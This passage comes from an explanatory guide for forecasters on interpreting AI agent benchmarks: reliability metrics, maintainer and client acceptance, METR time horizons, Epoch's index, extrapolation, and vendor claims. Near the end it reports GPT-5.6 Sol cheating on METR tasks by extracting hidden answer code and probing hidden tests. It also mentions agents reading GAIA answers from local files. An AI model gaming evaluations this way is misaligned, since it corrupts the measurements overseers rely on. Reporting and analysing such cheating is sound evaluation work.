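| 30% chance that any agent can pass by a shortcut | 46% | 10% |
| Grader wrongly fails 15% of agents that should pass | 63% | 14% |

Because false passes and false failures make results less informative, a forecaster should first ask whether a high score reflects shortcuts or contamination, and whether a low score reflects broken tasks, strict graders or a harness that held the agent back.

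## From a passed test to dependable, usable work

An agent could score 90% on the airline benchmark and still be of little use to the airline, even if the tasks are fair, the grader is accurate and the agent found no shortcut. It might change a booking correctly one day and get an identical request wrong the next. Or it might make the right change but send the customer an explanation so muddled that a clerk has to write another. Researchers can detect erratic behaviour by running each task many times. They find out whether the work is usable by asking people who know the job if they would accept it.

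### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts:

- **pass@k:** the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k:** the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts.

If an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

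Two agents can both score 90% on a single run but differ in consistency. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of completing any given task on each attempt, while a steady agent always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
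| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43% | 90% | 90% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can easily pick out a good attempt. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that works. An airline customer gets only one attempt, so pass^k is the better guide for customer service. If eight customers send the erratic agent the same request, there is only a 43% chance that all eight get the right result.

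If a vendor publishes only a 90% score, the agent's pass^8 could be anywhere from 43%, if it has a 90% chance of passing each task, to 90%, if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. The tester has to run each task repeatedly to narrow this range, and five runs per task are too few to measure pass^8 directly.

Repeated runs can also move a forecast further than a single run. Suppose an agent that is ready for unattended use completes a routine request 99% of the time, and an unready one does so 90% of the time. One success has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1 and raises a 30% estimate that the agent is ready to only 32%. Eight successes in a row have a ratio of about 2.1 and raise it to 48%. If the agent fails at least once in the eight attempts, the estimate falls from 30% to about 5.5%.

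Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, measure steadiness with a score from 0 to 1:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the steady agent scores 1. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

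With few runs, the score tends to be too high, because an erratic agent sometimes gets the same result on every run by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

The Princeton researchers also changed their consistency formula between the preprint and the final paper. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed. If an agent passed a task in four runs out of five, the change raised its score for that task from 0 to 0.36. Consistency scores from the preprint therefore make agents look more erratic than those in the final paper.

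### The Princeton reliability study

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

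They took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with 12 metrics.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, actions and costs | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, reformatted the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20% | Most agents cope with failures and new formats, but rewording still affects some of them |
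| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence now matches success rates better, but often fails to pick out the failures |
| Safety | Had a language model check the logs for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models break far fewer rules |

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so a well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an airline's AI agent reports 70% confidence on every request and succeeds on 70% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its confidence to decide which requests to send to a clerk.

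Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker completed 80.0% of its tasks but scored 0.54 for discrimination, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Agents also got better at following rules. On τ-bench, the rules included checking the customer's identity and charging the right amount. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would give a good score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

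Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to use similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

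The choice of scale makes progress in overall reliability look somewhat smaller than it is. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the agent with the lowest reliability scored 0.92 for robustness, so the overall score has little room to vary. The lowest-scoring agent is 0.31 short of a perfect score and the highest is 0.13 short, less than half as far. The finding on consistency does not depend on the choice of scale. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, presumably because it repeatedly failed the same tasks, and the most accurate scored 0.85. One agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

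The researchers used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one harness for each. They also turned off one source of randomness in models that allowed it, which may make those agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use. The final version has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Flaws in a benchmark can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. When the researchers put τ-bench's faulty tasks back in, agents looked more overconfident, because the grader marked some of their correct work as wrong. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their own folder or from public websites, and blocked both routes before the final tests.

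Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with 99% accuracy must have a pass^8 of at least 92% and an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, so a separate consistency test may soon add little on easy routine work. But an airline that used this agent for 10,000 requests a day would still get about 100 wrong, and it would need to know whether those errors all involve group bookings or could turn up anywhere.

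Agents with the same accuracy can need different amounts of human checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical auditing cases. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also reports its confidence, and a rule decides whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that met a target for accuracy after review, then tested it on held-back cases.

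Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. The target is low, since it allows almost a quarter of cases to be wrong after review, and the result covers only one kind of work. But a hospital comparing only the two accuracy scores would not have seen the difference in clinicians' time.

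### Code that maintainers would accept

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who also want it to be readable and to follow the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR reported how often code that passed the tests met this higher standard.

METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each change, the maintainers said whether they would merge it into the project's main code. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

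Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

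Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the problem even though they passed the tests. A programmer can tidy up awkward code in a few minutes, but may have to start again on a fix that doesn't work. Even when METR also counted changes that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the scores were only about half the test scores.

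METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would make the agents look worse. In the agents' favour, METR told maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

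METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which probably makes the gap look too large. When it checked 27 tasks, it found only one where valid work had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that this happens more often, since it found overly strict tests on about 15% of all tasks. Correcting for these tests would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

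METR also converted its results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks such gaps close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He says AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, the 8-minute horizon would reach 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months.

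That calculation assumes that the horizon for acceptable work grows as fast as the horizon for passing tests, and METR's data doesn't show whether it does. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field on release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There is good evidence of a large gap for models from 2024 and 2025, but little evidence about whether it is growing. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models might do better or worse.

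### Work that clients would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) applied a client's standard to computer work beyond programming, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the benchmark, which consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

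The best agent scored only 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models and compares the human verdicts with those of an AI judge that the testers built to save money.

| Agent | Spending limit per project | Automation rate, human reviewers | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
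| Manus, at launch | $30 | 2.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | Not given |

Fable 5's score is equivalent to about 38 projects out of 240, compared with six for the best agent at launch. Better models probably explain much of this rise, but the testers also improved the harness. They now give agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticises the work, and the agent doing the project then revises it. The published results do not separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the improved harness, so it is fairer to compare them with one another, though Fable 5 had a higher spending limit because it costs more to run.

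The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its estimates for the two newest models it graded were two to three times their true rates. One project asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software. A forecaster should therefore check whether people or an AI judge decided that work was acceptable, and should not compare scores from the two.

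The human reviewers' judgments are also open to question. Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time, but two reviewers who each rejected 97% of projects would agree about 94% of the time by chance. Epoch AI, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, lists this one as "Not enough info" on its page about the index.

The results also show that an agent's time horizon in programming doesn't predict which freelance jobs it can do. On this benchmark, agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Agents still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some artwork and code that would take a person hours.

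Even a very high automation rate would leave a lot of work untested. The benchmark excludes projects that require talking to clients, so it would not cover the airline's customer-service agent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark and two similar ones to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while people in most jobs have to work out what needs doing. Data from firms would also be needed to determine whether accepted work raises a firm's output.

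In July 2026 the leaderboard had no results for models newer than Fable 5. Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the organisation gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the available marks.

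That does not mean the agents finished 65% of the jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI reports that none of six models, including two still newer ones, met the standard it expects of employees. The tasks came from a single research organisation, so they can't provide a success rate for office work in general. But they show that the gap between partial credit and acceptable work remained in late 2026, even for the models at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index.

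### Research with no set answer

A freelance client says what the finished product should be, but researchers often have to decide what to try next without knowing whether it will work. A benchmark with fixed answers is a poor test of that. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of a good unpublished research paper and the paper's authors then grade its work. Using unpublished papers avoids contamination.

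In July 2026 the researchers reported two such tests, based on papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the programming and ran the experiments without human help. But they made no substantial progress on either research question, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

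Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both of these a quarter of the time. The researchers understand their own question better than an outside reviewer would, but may also prefer their own way of answering it. Still, the agents completed the engineering both times and then failed on the research question. On a programming benchmark, they would have received credit for the engineering without being tested on the research question. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so its results may not apply to the newest models.

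### How well benchmarks cover ordinary jobs

Agents might do much better or much worse in untested occupations than in tested ones. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examines which jobs agent benchmarks cover. The researchers collected more than 10,000 examples from 43 benchmarks and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match each one to work activities and skills in a US government database of occupations. For instance, a programming exercise might match the activity of writing and maintaining computer programs.

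| Occupation group | Benchmark examples | US workers | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | About 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | About 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | About 61 |

Relative to the number of workers, computer and mathematical jobs have about 27 times as many benchmark examples as management. US employers spend more than twice as much on wages for managers as for computer and mathematical workers, so pay does not explain the difference. Programming has more examples because it is easier to test, since software can check the results.

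Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the computer-based work activities in the database and 85.4% of the skills. The two figures differ because a skill such as working with computers is common to many jobs. A benchmark can test the skill without testing whether an agent can use it to prepare a budget or schedule a team's work. The figures are approximate because a model did the matching and one example could count towards several occupations. A covered activity may also have only a few poor tasks.

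A jump in programming scores is therefore good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about management or office work. For the 43.5% of activities that none of the benchmarks covered, a forecaster has to look at how organisations use agents or assume that ability in one kind of work carries over to another. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since even Fable 5 failed more than four-fifths of the index's projects.

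## Following benchmark results over time

Forecasters usually care more about how fast scores are rising than about any single score. The simplest method is to plot successive models' scores on one benchmark and extend the line, but this is misleading even when the tasks are sound and the grader is accurate.

### Why one benchmark's curve misleads

Suppose agents improve by exactly the same amount every year. Most tasks in the airline benchmark are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy ones and a few very hard ones. The scores might then look like this (the numbers are invented and follow a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities):

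| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

In the first two years agents fail nearly every task, and a forecaster might conclude that they can't do the work. In year 5, a straight line through the latest scores gives a forecast of 96% for the next year and more than 100% for the year after. By year 8 the agents are improving as fast as ever, but progress seems to have stopped because the benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates one agent from another. On this curve, a rise from 2% to 12% takes as much improvement as a rise from 50% to 88%.

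Designers respond to saturation by writing a harder test, and agents that had nearly perfect scores start again near the bottom, so the old and new curves cannot simply be joined. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before language-model agents. In 2013 a forecaster could perhaps have predicted speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have told from that curve that reading-comprehension scores would take off after 2016. Two organisations have tried to solve this by putting easy and hard tests on a common scale.

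### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time as the common scale. A task that takes a skilled person an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, whichever benchmark it came from. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
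2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Because of the logarithm, going from ten minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. The curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

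Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points give a β of about 0.56. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

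A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

The hours are also easy to misread. METR compares agents with a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and an experienced employee might be much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. When project maintainers judged the work instead, as described in the previous section, one model's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8.

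Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the measure itself, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Witkin's objection to the sample therefore weakens claims such as "this agent can do a five-hour task" more than claims about the rate of improvement. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

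*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that steady doubling follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve and adds mainly models that it expects to push the frontier. This is overstated, because the horizon would stop rising if new models stopped solving longer tasks, whatever formula METR used. The objection is more useful as a warning about the top of the range, where solving one more long task can change a model's estimate substantially.

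### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks and needs no human times. Each model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets numbers for its difficulty and for how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once, using the curve:

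expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

This links agents that never took the same test. As an invented example, suppose a is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. On the easy benchmark, agent A scores 50% and agent B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the hard benchmark, B scores 12% and agent C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A never took the hard benchmark. When the easy benchmark saturates, the index can continue on the hard one, as long as enough models have taken both.

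Points on the ECI have no everyday meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb for interpreting them. Among the models METR has measured, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a rise of 15 points would suggest three doublings, or a horizon eight times as long. The index also averages over different kinds of work, so a jump in programming and mathematics can raise it without any improvement in office work.

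The trend depends on which models are included. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company in autumn 2026 found that its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

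Outsiders cannot fully check the larger claim about why progress sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. A forecaster who expects the faster pace to continue needs to know which explanation is right, because a company cannot raise its spending at the same rate forever.

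### A worked extrapolation

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. A forecaster who wants the leading model's horizon a year later can use:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

METR has published doubling times for three periods. The last column applies the same formula to both ends of the range for Opus 4.5.

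| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Range from the starting value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

All three forecasts use the same starting value and formula, but the highest is nearly five times the lowest. The gap grows with time. For November 2027, the post-2024 trend gives about 1,600 hours (40 working weeks), while the full-series trend gives about 70 hours (less than two working weeks).

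The choice of tasks matters nearly as much as the choice of period. On METR's older task set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Those figures lead to a forecast of 49 hours instead of 93, though they describe much the same models over the same period. For the newer set, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and fixed or dropped faulty ones. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and both changes made the trend line steeper.

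A long period includes more models, but the early ones, such as GPT-2, differ greatly from current agents. A short period follows recent changes more closely, but a few models can determine the result. The best reason to prefer one period is an explanation of what caused the recent pace and whether it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was still a small part of their budgets. If that is right, the 89-day doubling time describes a temporary burst. A forecaster with no view about the cause has little basis for choosing one row of the table and should keep all three.

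### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

All three forecasts for November 2026 are above 16 hours. METR has warned since May that its measurements are unreliable beyond that length. Its 228 tasks include 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

Fitting the logistic curve requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Without enough failures, many different curves fit the results almost equally well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The time horizon was supposed to avoid saturation but only postponed it, and METR's *February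 2026 progress report* (2026) was already calling the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

Cheating by models is a further difficulty, which became clear with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs, as the figures in R&D World show.

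| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate capability, while counting it as a success gives credit for cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the range became so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that its own prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

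How cheating is scored has a large effect on the trend. Seven months after Opus 4.5, the 196-day doubling time predicts a horizon of about 11 hours, and the 89-day one predicts about 28. Sol falls almost exactly on the slower line if cheating counts as failure, but far above the faster one if METR discards those runs. If a chart includes only one of Sol's three points, the trend it shows depends largely on which point was chosen.

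Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, gives somewhat better evidence. It joined METR's chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The slow trend did not reach that length until the autumn, so the 19-hour forecast was probably too low. This suite can't show whether 37 or 93 hours was closer. Naam reproduces an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. But Todd converted Anthropic's index into hours, so his figure is another extrapolation and can't confirm the middle row of the table.

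METR has been moving to other tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of judging arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

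This is a replacement in the sense described above, so a forecaster should add a new horizon to the old trend line only if METR has also run older models on the new tasks. The results on judgement also suggest keeping a separate trend for each kind of work, since a single line would mostly follow whichever kind is most common in the suite.

### How forecasts based on benchmarks have done

Forecasters have sometimes mispredicted the next year's benchmark scores, and sometimes predicted them correctly but misjudged what they meant for real work. One of these errors has been much larger than the other.

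*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter on tdo's page noted that the best score was about 75%. The scenario's curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon.

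Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview with a four-hour horizon in early 2026, so the curve's prediction was too early, but apparently by months rather than years. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon, so the new tasks may account for some of the catching up.

Other forecasters underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes forecasts from January 2026 that seemed much too conservative a month later. The researcher had started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and a long-run trend that implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

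Opinions have moved with each new result. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in November that an "intelligence explosion" would come "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz asks why METR's report should have caused such large revisions when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. His complaint is fair, because a report that confirms what a forecaster should already believe should change the forecast only slightly. He also warns that small changes in an exponential trend can move a predicted date a long way. This problem is worse when predicting dramatic events than when predicting scores, because no one has observed how high a score must be before such an event occurs.

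Errors about what benchmark scores imply for real work have been larger. Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. Agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests) and about nine minutes at Google. The projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at the fastest doubling rate METR has published and more than two and a half years at the slowest.

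Part of this gap arises because task length is measured by how long different people take. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. If experts are ten times as fast, agents at OpenAI do only about three times worse than the benchmarks imply. If their speed advantage is smaller, more of the gap comes from messy requests, missing context and work that can't be scored automatically.

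Naam also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for real research tasks, which allow a rough check of this claim. The lower half of the table comes from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two rates for each month, treating each group of tasks as having a single typical length.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
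| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The fit is crude because it uses only two rates for each month, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, the October figure agrees with Naam's, and the difference in growth between the two horizons is plausible given the slow gains in consistency described in the previous section.

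Naam's conclusion therefore holds for work that has to succeed four times in five, but much less for work where a person can check the results and discard half of them. Even the 50% figure is an average over very different jobs. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

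## Reading vendor announcements and customer case studies

The success rates at the end of the previous section are OpenAI's figures for its own agents. Much of the public evidence about agents at work also comes from companies that sell agents and from customers who agree to appear in their publicity. Most of these statements are probably true, but a forecaster still needs to ask what the company would have published if the product had been weaker.

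### The parts of a release announcement

Announcements of new models draw on the same six kinds of material: benchmark scores, demonstrations, customer quotations, terms of availability, prices and a system card, which is the developer's report on its safety tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI also reported gains of 9% on a science benchmark and 6.2% on a test of office documents.

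OpenAI chose these benchmarks, and a company with a weaker model could have chosen others. If a new model is no better than the old one and has an even chance of scoring slightly higher by luck on each of 20 benchmarks, the company will have at least six gains to report about 98% of the time. Luck rarely produces large gains, so the size of the gains matters too, but a gain "of 5.2%" could mean a rise from 50% to either 52.6% or 55.2%. A different harness can also produce a gain. An outsider can at least compare the list of benchmarks with the one in the company's previous announcement and ask why any have disappeared.

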